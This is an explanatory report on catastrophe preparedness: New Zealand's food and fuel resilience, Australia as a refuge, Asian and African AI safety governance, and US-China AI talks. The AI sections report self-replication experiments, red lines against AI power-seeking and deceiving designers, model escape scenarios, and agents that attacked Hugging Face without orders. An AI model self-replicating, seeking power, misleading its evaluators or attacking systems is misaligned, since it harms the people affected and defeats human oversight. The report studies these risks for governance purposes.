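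Cows can live on hardy grasses, but people would need far less land if they ate crops directly. Wilson and colleagues used linear programming, a method for finding the best mix that meets fixed requirements, to calculate the smallest area that would supply everyone with enough energy and protein. Wheat with some carrots needed the least land. At the yields they assumed, a hectare of wheat supplies energy for about 44 people and protein for 45, while a hectare of carrots supplies energy for 59 but protein for only 24. Wheat alone therefore leaves a slight surplus of protein, and replacing a little of it with carrots uses up that surplus and adds energy. About 116,000 hectares would feed the country in normal weather, and nearly 300,000 would be needed if yields fell by 61 per cent.

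Farmers could not make the change immediately. They sow winter wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer, so after a war in spring, the first enlarged harvest would be more than a year away. Until then, the country would depend on milk, slaughtered livestock and any stocks it had.

### Diesel from port to plate

Diesel shows why a surplus on paper might not reach anyone. New Zealand has refined no oil since its only refinery, at Marsden Point, closed in 2022. Tankers bring finished fuel from Asian refineries, and a war between the great powers could stop them within days. Since January 2025 the government has required importers to hold 21 days' supply of diesel. The country burns roughly 10 million litres a day, so the reserve is about

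21 × 10 million = 210 million litres.

Trucks carry the diesel from the ports to farms, where it runs the machines that plough, sow and harvest. Other trucks collect milk from the farms every day. If they stop, farmers soon have to pour the milk away, because their tanks are full and the cows still need milking. The big factories that turn the milk into powder need power, packaging and spare parts. Trucks also take the powder to shops, where customers need money to buy it. Newshub's *New study reveals how New Zealand's food supply would cope* (2023) reports the researchers' warning that the financial system would probably collapse, so the government might have to ration food and give priority to essential workers and people in the greatest need.

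The farm work itself needs little fuel. In a paper on imported fuel and agriculture, Boyd and other colleagues estimated that growing enough wheat for the whole population would take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year in a normal climate. Potatoes would take 12.3 million and dairy 38.7 million. Wheat would therefore need about half a day's normal national consumption, and dairy four days' worth. The reserve could cover either if the government set the fuel aside at once, but three weeks of normal driving would use it up. Ambulances, freight trucks and hospital generators would also need fuel from it.

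Stored diesel deteriorates, so New Zealand would eventually need its own supply. Boyd and his colleagues suggest biodiesel from canola, an oilseed that withstands frost. The wheat would take about a quarter of the land that now grows grain, and canola for the farm machinery another 1 to 7 per cent. The land is available, but somebody would have to build the biodiesel refineries before the catastrophe. Reopening the Marsden Point oil refinery would help less, because it ran mainly on imported crude.

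Besides diesel, farmers rely on imported seeds, fertilizer, pesticides and machine parts, and each shortage can cause others. For example, a power station may fail for lack of a replacement part, which would stop milking machines and water pumps. Boyd and Wilson think New Zealand could decline to a non-industrial society like those of the eighteenth century. They disagree with Toby Ord, who wrote that it was hard to see why the country "wouldn't make it through with most of their technology (and institutions) intact". They agree with him that nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone, but humanity's recovery would be much less certain if even the best-placed countries lost their industry.

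### What they asked for and what the government did

A national study in 1987 found that losing trade in a nuclear war would severely disrupt New Zealand even if no bomb fell nearby and the climate did not change. Boyd and Wilson want the government to repeat that study, rehearse its response and publish a national risk assessment that includes nuclear winter and the loss of trade. They renewed the call in *Putin and the Bomb* in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

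Their Aotearoa New Zealand Catastrophe Resilience Project (NZCat) developed these ideas into a longer programme in 2023. It recommended a plan for supplying food, water, energy, transport and communications without imports. Its proposals included local biofuel, more coastal shipping, joint planning with Australia, and a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who could keep pressing ministers after media coverage faded. Many of the measures would also be useful in ordinary times. For example, electric trains and local biofuel would cut emissions, and coastal ships can keep supplies moving when an earthquake blocks the roads.

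The government has adopted little of this. Its first National Security Strategy, published in August 2023, covered threats such as terrorism, foreign interference and cyberattacks, but nuclear winter was not among its main concerns. The fuel reserve is an improvement, though officials designed it for a late tanker or a broken pipeline rather than years without trade. A draft government briefing on resilience in 2025 argued for investing before disasters instead of rebuilding after them, but largely left out global catastrophes. In August 2026 Boyd and his co-authors were still recommending that countries add them to their national risk registers.

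New Zealand gives little support to the fear that a country with a good plan for surviving a nuclear war will try less hard to prevent one. It has campaigned against nuclear weapons since the 1980s and helped persuade the United Nations to set up the scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. It also has no nuclear weapons, so its preparations can hardly make it more reckless. The fear is more reasonable if a government with nuclear weapons, or rich people with influence over such a government, expected to find shelter in the southern hemisphere.

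### Why Australia came first in 2026

In a 2026 review, Jehn and colleagues, including Boyd and Luke Kemp, examined which places could best withstand pandemics, the loss of sunlight, and the loss of electricity and other infrastructure. They searched English-language publications and narrowed the 3,200 results to 75 documents, and specialists added 77 on subjects the search had missed. The team then counted how often a document named a country as resilient or vulnerable. They also counted their own inferences, such as when a country had features that a document associated with resilience.

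Australia had the most mentions and was the only country directly named in the documents as resilient to all three kinds of catastrophe. New Zealand and Japan also appeared in all three groups once the team added its inferences. For the loss of sunlight alone, the reviewers ranked Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand next after Australia.

A count of mentions partly measures how much researchers have studied a country. Suppose two countries are equally resilient and three-quarters of the papers on each are favourable. If 20 papers discuss the first and 4 discuss the second, the first gets 15 favourable mentions and the second gets 3. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a small group wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Boyd belongs to that group, so the review is not fully independent support for his earlier rankings. Uruguay may have a low count mainly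 because few people have studied it. Jehn and colleagues want readers to treat the countries as examples and "not as a definitive ranking".

Which of the two countries ranks higher also depends on the danger and the measure. *Study finds New Zealand is best placed to survive a global collapse* (Simpson, 2021) reported that researchers at Anglia Ruskin University in Britain had ranked New Zealand first. The preprint of *No Place to Hide?*, by Jehn and colleagues, gave Australia and New Zealand equal prominence.

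Some traits that protect a country in one catastrophe make it more vulnerable in another. Remoteness keeps out disease, but also replacement transformers after a solar storm. New Zealand and Tasmania lie in a zone where such storms are more likely to damage power grids. A large industrial base can make emergency food, but it relies on digital systems that hackers can attack. David Denkenberger of ALLFED told Live Science that researchers should next estimate how likely and how severe each catastrophe is. Those estimates are needed to judge whether Australia's advantage in a nuclear winter outweighs a disadvantage in another catastrophe.

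Australia's alliance with the United States is a disadvantage because the country hosts American military facilities, including the Pine Gap intelligence base near Alice Springs, that an enemy might attack in a nuclear war. New Zealand bans nuclear-armed ships and is a less obvious target. A government might still attack a country with food and working ports to seize them or deny them to a rival, though few navies could mount a distant invasion after a nuclear exchange.

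Another complaint is that plans for refuges help only people lucky enough to live in one. Australians and New Zealanders make up about 0.4 per cent of humanity. Hindustan Times mentions billionaires looking for bunkers in New Zealand, and notes that plans to save a few people are of limited value when the systems that supply food, medicine and energy fail worldwide. Jehn and colleagues answer part of the complaint by pointing out that although a country outside the southern hemisphere can't change its location, it can reduce corruption and inequality, store food and spread power generation over many sites. They also suggest that Australia and New Zealand hold food stocks and seed banks for the rest of the world. Those stocks would help foreigners only if both governments agreed in advance to share them, and voters might resist sharing during a famine.

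### Four Australian groups

Australian campaigners have mostly worked on preventing catastrophes rather than surviving them. The Commission for the Human Future, a group of scientists and public figures in Canberra, takes the broadest view. John Hewson, a former leader of the conservative Liberal Party, was its first chair, and the science writer Julian Cribb helped to found it. In 2020 it listed ten connected threats, including global warming, food insecurity, nuclear weapons, pandemics, pollution, uncontrolled technology and the failure of governments to understand the other nine. The list is closer to the Global Challenges Foundation's view of catastrophe than to the core's. The commission wanted governments to tackle the threats together, because a solution to one can worsen another.

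At Breakthrough, a climate research centre in Melbourne, David Spratt and former Australian Coal Association chair Ian Dunlop argue that planners should prepare for the worst plausible outcome rather than the most likely one. In 2019 they described a scenario in which the world warms 3°C by 2050 and more than a billion people may have to move. Several climate scientists objected that the scenario, and especially the headlines it inspired, went beyond the evidence. The centre's approach makes more sense as a test of governments' readiness than as a forecast.

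Climate change also weakens the case for Australia as a refuge. Jehn and colleagues consider it one of the most climate-vulnerable rich countries because of its droughts, floods, bushfires and long coastline. Jehn told ScienceAlert that Australia still "fares well" despite these problems. This may not hold for a catastrophe late this century, after decades of further warming have reduced the harvests that produce its food surplus.

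Global Shield Australia, part of an international advocacy organization, wants the federal government to assess all major national risks regularly and in public. The government published a detailed assessment of climate risks in September 2025, but planners need to compare those risks with a pandemic, a war or a long loss of trade. A single assessment could show that the same diesel reserve or emergency radio network would help in all of them. Boyd and Wilson want New Zealand to do much the same, so officials in the two countries could share the work.

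Good Ancestors, a charity that proposes policies to protect future generations, has worked more on AI and on preventing engineered diseases. It campaigned for an Australian AI safety institute and for legally binding duties on developers of the most capable models. An island refuge could withstand some harms involving AI, for example by closing its border to a disease designed with AI or running its power grid by hand after a cyberattack. But it would offer little protection against an AI system that tried to kill or control everyone, which would have no reason to spare Australia and could reach it immediately through internet cables. Jehn and colleagues left AI out of their review, so Australia's first place is not evidence that it would survive such an attack.

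In November 2025 the Australian government announced an AI safety institute, as campaigners had wanted, with about 30 million Australian dollars. A week later it published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws instead of the new mandatory rules they had also sought. The institute can test models and advise ministers, but it cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

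## Catastrophic AI risk in China, Singapore, India and Japan

An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in California could reach Beijing or Singapore as quickly as Sydney. China also builds some of the most capable models, so an escape could start there too. Asian groups that study global catastrophes mostly work on AI, and most have close ties to the state through advising ministries, sitting on official committees or belonging to public institutes.

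They argue that safety and development belong together. At Davos in January 2025, the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, whose driver can accelerate with confidence only if the brakes work. If he is right, a ministry that wants economic growth should fund safety research. PauseAI, by contrast, asks governments to hold back the technology. Staying close to the state is also practical, because Chinese police would soon end a street protest. An alarming newspaper article puts little electoral pressure on an official in Beijing, but he may read a memo from a scientist on a committee he appointed.

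### Yellow lines and red lines

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI in Beijing in 2020. It presents itself as independent of government, advises Chinese developers and officials, and reports in English on debates that few foreigners can follow. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most capable models and traced a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio.

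In July 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. Developers who follow it consider where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. For example, if a model that can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus runs only inside a locked laboratory, hardly anyone who wants such a virus can use it. Once the developer publishes it for anyone to download, some of those people can use it, and the developer cannot take it back. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models this way.

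The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk nobody should accept. A developer may release a model below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone between the lines, the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled access. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or release. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested recent models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks.

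In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

The Shanghai laboratory's guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", is that a model's safety should rise in step with its ability, along the diagonal of a graph. Developers should not let safety fall far behind ability, which is dangerous, or push it far ahead, which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, thinks would hold back useful technology. The principle expresses the same idea as Ding's comparison with a car. But ability and safety have no common unit, so nobody can say whether a given model lies on the diagonal. The yellow and red lines are more useful because a test can show that a model has crossed one.

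### How officials describe loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so official lists of AI risks include both leaked data and forbidden political content and machines that escape human control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), written by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes a short passage on AI that might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people.

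In the second version of the framework, published in September 2025, the committee made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It also began to grade risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A third version followed in September 2026. Concordia's newsletter reported that month that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

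All this is guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes the second version as non-binding, though it may preview standards and perhaps regulations. When Chinese institutions become specific, they mostly turn to nearer dangers:

- A 90-page report on AI agents by the standards committee deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.
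- An emergency-response standard for AI does not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out.
- A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that human-level AI could escape control but made this a medium-to-low priority, because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes its report.

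The think tank made that ranking before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It also ranked the danger largely by likelihood, which is a poor guide on its own, as ORCG's comparison of floods with nuclear winter showed.

The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China abroad. According to a Carnegie Endowment study (2025), it launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing universities and institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, so unlike the British institute it has no large testing laboratory of its own. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reports that the association held the conference's first plenary on AI safety. The head of a state-affiliated think tank warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological,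 radiological and nuclear materials.

### What scientists signed

Chinese scientists have given stronger warnings than officials have. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction because people had not yet found a way to protect themselves. He also signed a one-sentence American statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

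The best-known joint effort is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng from China. They agreed on five red lines:

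1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
2. None should take actions that unduly increase its own power.
3. None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. None should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.
5. None should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

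The other four lines depend on the fifth, because a test for them is worthless if the model can fake the result. In Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton, Yao and others said that developers should have to show that their systems are safe before releasing them. No government has made the five lines law.

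One reason is that scientists disagree about when a model has crossed the red lines. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two freely available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, control of the computers they ran on and told them to replicate. In ten trials each, Meta's model produced a separate running copy five times and Alibaba's nine times. The team announced that AI had passed the red line for self-replication. Seven months later the Shanghai AI Laboratory put most of the models it tested in the green zone for the same danger. The two teams evidently drew the line in different places. Copying files on one's own machine, on instruction, is much easier than breaking into someone else's machine and paying for the electricity. Similarly, whether the agents that carried out the July attack without orders crossed the fourth red line depends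 on how much damage counts as serious.

### What companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to test their models for dangers and to be open about their safety work. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Scott Singer sees "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. But the state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a low priority tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against helping hackers.

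Some companies have since changed their practice. In September and October 2026, Concordia's newsletter covered the staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. These steps are voluntary, and a company can worry about hackers without believing that its model could overpower humanity.

### Whether insiders can object

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, doubts that scientists and companies can speak freely when the Communist Party's goals come first. It also considers some of what the state calls safety to be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Under Chinese rules, for example, a chatbot counts as safer if it refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Regulators and researchers also overlap heavily. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou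 chairs the national working group on AI safety standards, and his vice-chairs come from state security and police bodies.

Groups in China can clearly criticize companies. Concordia publishes poor results for named developers' models, and the think tank judged coding models harshly. Mild criticism of officials is also possible. Besides noting the gap in the emergency standard, Concordia has written that an arms control white paper left out most AI-related weapons risks and that the implementation of China's global action plan on AI was unclear. It wrote this in English, in a newsletter for foreigners, and pointed out omissions without calling any policy wrong. It is hard to find a Chinese safety group that has publicly opposed the state's use of AI for surveillance or military purposes.

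The most worrying precedent is the treatment of Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan who warned colleagues online on 30 December 2019 about a new disease that resembled SARS. Police made him sign a reprimand for spreading rumours. He died of COVID-19 in February 2020, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only in March. An engineer who saw a model escape from a politically important laboratory might well remember Li's case and hesitate to report the escape. A scientist on a government committee could pass on a warning privately, but only if somebody inside the laboratory was willing to speak first.

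Being an insider does not guarantee influence either. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an intense academic debate that seems to have had limited effect on policy. The official frameworks did move towards the scientists' concerns between 2024 and 2026, but models also became much more capable in those years, and officials could have reached similar conclusions on their own.

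### Singapore as a meeting place

Singapore builds no leading model either, but its government argues that it should not leave safety to others. At a panel during India's AI summit on 20 February 2026, the minister Josephine Teo compared AI to aviation, saying that Singapore makes no aircraft but cannot run a busy airport without caring how other countries build and maintain them. In the same discussion, reported in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), she suggested that standards and insurance could protect customers who can't check a model themselves. She also warned that badly aimed rules may slow innovation and, worse, give citizens a false sense of safety.

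In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff of American laboratories and Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. If one of these safeguards fails, another may still prevent a disaster.

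The organizers looked for research that rivals can share without giving each other an advantage. Competing airlines share information about accidents because every crash frightens passengers away from all of them. Similarly, a better test for deception protects both countries without giving either a stronger model. But some safety research does improve models. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product or weapon, so governments will hesitate to share the results that matter most.

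Singapore's claim to be neutral ground rests on its good relations with the United States and China, and researchers from both countries have met there. But its neutrality is limited by its membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group that *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes as securing supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. China has 29 signatories for its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Scientists can probably keep meeting in Singapore, but its government may find it harder to mediate between the two blocs.

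### India puts development first

The first global AI summit, in Britain in 2023, was about catastrophic risk. The series' February 2026 summit, in New Delhi, had the theme "People, Planet, Progress", and the hosts emphasized farming, health care, Indian languages and access to computing power. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven areas of work. Nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that set no limits on dangerous models.

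Catastrophic risk remained a minor topic on the programme. Five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio presented the safety report at Teo's panel and warned that AI agents were beginning to interact with one another in ways that scientists had hardly studied.

India's priorities were similar to those of other governments. Before the UN's dialogue in Geneva, governments were the only group to rank help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. A minister whose voters lack doctors may reasonably see a delay in medical AI as a danger in itself. This supports using today's models, but not accepting an untested system that its developer may be unable to control. India's national guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, but one of their principles is "innovation over restraint".

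### Living with AI in Japan

Japanese researchers have asked how people should live if they cannot control AI, a question that most safety researchers avoid. The AI Alignment Network, which the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai and others set up in Tokyo in 2023, connects Japanese scientists with alignment researchers abroad. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, has developed the network's most distinctive idea, "post-singularity symbiosis". He assumes that AI will one day far exceed human intelligence and that people may not be able to control it permanently. He wants researchers to study how such systems would behave, how people could encourage them to value human life, and how people themselves would have to change. Zeng, in Beijing, has written about a similar symbiosis.

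Like ALLFED, Yamakawa's programme plans for what to do if prevention fails. ALLFED can test some of its ideas, for example by growing potatoes in a cold greenhouse, but nobody can yet experiment on a superhuman AI. Planning for coexistence might also make people more willing to give up control. Like Yamakawa, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted in November 2026 that people could control AI a thousand times more capable than they are, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as rejecting any "handover" of society.

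Groups elsewhere in the region are young. AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit founded in 2024, trains civil servants and connects researchers, mainly in South-East Asia. It assumes that a ministry in Manila or Jakarta needs staff who understand the risks before it can use any framework.

### Work on other catastrophes

Very few researchers or campaigners in Asia who work on dangers other than AI call their work existential-risk research. In 2021 Tianjin University and foreign partners completed guidelines to help biologists keep their research from contributing to weapons. China is preparing to hit a small asteroid with a spacecraft to test whether the impact can change the asteroid's path. In Japan, survivors of the atomic bombings have campaigned against nuclear weapons for seventy years, and their organization, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

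China's grain reserves may be the largest preparation for a catastrophe, though nobody built them for that purpose. By American estimates, China stores about half of the world's wheat reserves and more than half of its maize reserves, mainly to keep food supplies and prices stable. After a volcanic eruption, these stocks could feed people while farmers changed crops. They would not last through several years of nuclear winter, and there is little sign that Asian AI safety groups have studied how to use them.

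### An alert channel between Beijing and Washington

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped, but the two sides agreed to resume them after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) welcomed the end of a two-year freeze.

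In September the United States and China added a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official accounts, which match almost word for word except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

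A calculation shows what such a channel could do. Suppose that American officials detect ten break-ins by Chinese AI systems, that eight are deliberate attacks and two are accidents, and that all ten look alike. China reports 90 per cent of the accidents, but it also passes off 10 per cent of the attacks as accidents. The chance that a reported break-in really was an accident is

(2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 per cent,

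compared with 20 per cent before the report. That might persuade a president to wait before retaliating. If China lied about half of its attacks, the figure would fall to 31 per cent, and an alert would calm nobody.

The channel also depends on each government learning of accidents at home. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The doubt about independent criticism matters here because Beijing cannot send an alert about an accident if the engineer who saw it stayed silent. American companies don't reliably disclose incidents either. OpenAI, for example, failed to report the RubyGems incident to the EU.

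Each side suspects the other's motives. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that Washington should combine narrow talks with tight controls on chips. Chinese scholars can point to such controls as a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is meant to keep China behind. A paper from Fudan University notes that during the May summit Anthropic, a company known for its warnings about AI, published a report on how Chinese laboratories might use loopholes in the controls to catch up.

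On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened its chip restrictions. On the 19th Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent then announced that the presidents wanted a human involved in every major military operation, but VOA found no written statement that included this. Scientists from both countries had set out far more in writing in Beijing in 2024, but none of them could bind a government.

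## African researchers on countries without leading AI laboratories

The United States and China can bargain over AI because their companies build the leading models. No African company does, and most AI governance research has focused on the United States, China and Europe. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that this focus is a mistake. They think some Global South countries, such as India and Singapore, could affect whether anyone builds AI that surpasses the best humans and pursues its own aims. Companies may train models in these countries, hire workers there to rate the models' answers, or publish models that local programmers can alter. These countries' diplomats also help write international rules.

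### A research programme in Nairobi

Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which began in Nairobi in 2022. He has taught at Strathmore Law School there and studied for a doctorate at Cambridge, according to *Cecil Abungu*, a profile by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2024 the ILINA Program offered African undergraduates a summer seminar and paid recent graduates $3,500 each for a three-month research project. They could study pandemics or animal welfare as well as AI.

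AI has since become the main focus. Topics in the ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included how to make Global South governments more concerned about existential risk, and what influence they have over AI development. *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas for the fifth round of fellowships. These are closer to the daily work of lawyers and officials, and include African AI policy, the effect of EU law on poorer countries, and tests of how people could misuse models in sectors such as health care.

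ILINA also wants fellows to work out what the law should require when whistleblowers report risks that experts dispute. Suppose an engineer thinks a model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping during a test. Laws written for fraud often protect employees who have a "reasonable belief" that something is wrong. If half the experts consider an escape impossible, a court might find the engineer's belief unreasonable, and she could lose her job for reporting the risk.

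### Where companies train their models

A government can inspect computers on its territory, demand reports on large training runs and order them stopped. Abungu and his co-authors pointed to AIRAWAT, an Indian government supercomputer that ranked 75th in the world in 2023, and to plans by Amazon and Microsoft for huge data centres in India. They suggested that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts of power to train the most capable models.

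That figure is now far too low. With cooling, 10 megawatts can run about 7,000 chips of the kind in the treaty example. In a day they perform

7,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 86,400 ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 operations,

so they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about six weeks. But the largest training runs of 2025 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, which would keep the same data centre busy for more than five years. India is attracting much bigger sites, including a 15-billion-dollar Google project announced in October 2025. Africa has little on this scale. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, planned in 2025 to spread about 12,000 advanced chips over five countries, barely more than the treaty example puts in one place.

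Abungu and his co-authors also thought the United States was unlikely to keep the best chips from countries like India. But in January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many chips India, Singapore and many other countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Still, a country that needs American permission to buy chips would find it hard to discipline American companies. A company that dislikes inspections can also train its models elsewhere, unless the possible host countries agree on common rules.

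The four claims do not include minerals, which may seem a more obvious source of African power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt. It stopped exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled. However, most cobalt goes into batteries, so a longer ban would hurt carmakers well before it stopped an AI laboratory.

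### Who rates the answers

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models more helpful and less harmful. A model writes several answers to a question, and people choose the best. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. Much of the human work, including the related labelling of harmful text, has gone to poorer countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm, paid Kenyans about 13 to 16 dollars a day to label data, and OpenAI was one of its customers.

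Abungu and colleagues propose higher minimum wages, psychological support for the workers and higher taxes on the industry. These measures would improve conditions for workers and make highly capable AI more expensive to build. But employing 1,000 workers at 15 dollars a day for 250 days a year costs only 3.75 million dollars, so doubling their pay would add less than a thousandth of the 4 billion dollars that Amazon offered to invest in Anthropic in 2023. The measures could even backfire by raising the price of a step that makes models safer.

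Companies can also leave, as Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, did in March 2024 when it abruptly cut off its workers in Kenya. Developers now rely more on feedback from other models, on paid specialists, and on mathematics and programming tasks that software can mark. Abungu and his co-authors had foreseen that AI feedback might displace human raters and weaken their argument. Kenyan data workers have since organized to demand better conditions, and they are much more likely to win those than to slow down AI.

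### Who can alter a published model

When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, others can train it further on modest equipment. In 2023 researchers made a chatbot called Vicuna by training one of Meta's smaller models on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated its answers at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. In more targeted tests, such imitations mostly copied the larger model's style but lacked its knowledge. Orca, which also learned from a larger model's explanations, did better. Abungu and his co-authors conclude that programmers in India or Singapore might one day turn a published model into an equally powerful but more dangerous one. They propose requiring developers to assess the risks and, in severe or very uncertain cases, to get approval before release.

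Companies have continued to publish models. In 2025 Meta became more cautious about publishing its best work, but Chinese companies publish many of their models. AI Singapore, a national programme, has adapted Alibaba's Qwen for South-East Asian languages, and the Indian company Sarvam has built on a model from Mistral.

These are useful products from known organizations that a regulator could easily find. Someone who secretly removes a model's safeguards is harder to catch and could live anywhere, including California. Every government has some work to do on this danger, so it is a weak reason to focus on the Global South. Singapore is also a poor guide to Africa, because it is richer than most of Europe and came third in a 2023 ranking of countries' AI capacity. South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya 62nd.

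### Influence through treaties

Fourth, Abungu and his co-authors infer from past negotiations that coalitions of developing countries and their allies could strengthen an AI treaty. A trade agreement of the 1990s required countries to protect patents on medicines for at least 20 years, while HIV was killing large numbers of people in southern Africa. In 2001 African governments and their allies won a declaration that countries could license cheaper copies without the patent owner's consent. In 2015 India led developing countries in insisting that rich states do more under the Paris climate agreement. Similar coalitions could also weaken an AI treaty if their members came to believe that highly capable AI was essential for development.

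The comparison is imperfect because in both negotiations poorer countries won more freedom for themselves, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the United States and China. Nuclear diplomacy is a closer but less encouraging match. Non-aligned states obtained fairer reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons, and India never joined the treaty and built its own.

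Events since 2023 support both the hope and the fear. Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 although it had no institute of its own, and a large majority at the UN approved the scientific panel despite American opposition. But India's guidelines favour innovation over restraint, and African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund to develop AI. Abungu and his co-authors want to bring such governments into negotiations early and train their officials, because countries that have to fight to be included may distrust whatever the others propose.

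A country's large number of users could also give its government influence. India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, and in a 2025 survey about 42 per cent of Kenyan internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month. But many of these users pay nothing, so OpenAI would have much less to lose from a threatened ban there than from one in Europe.

### What Cape Town studies

Two groups in Cape Town study AI safety in different senses. Members of the first, a local community of researchers, worked on tests for Britain's AI Safety Institute that measure what AI can do without supervision, according to AI Safety Cape Town's *Community Update*. Speakers at AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025) covered cheaper ways of testing whether an AI agent could copy itself and survive. A complete test might require the agent to earn money, rent a computer and install itself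 there, so researchers look for shorter tasks that predict the result.

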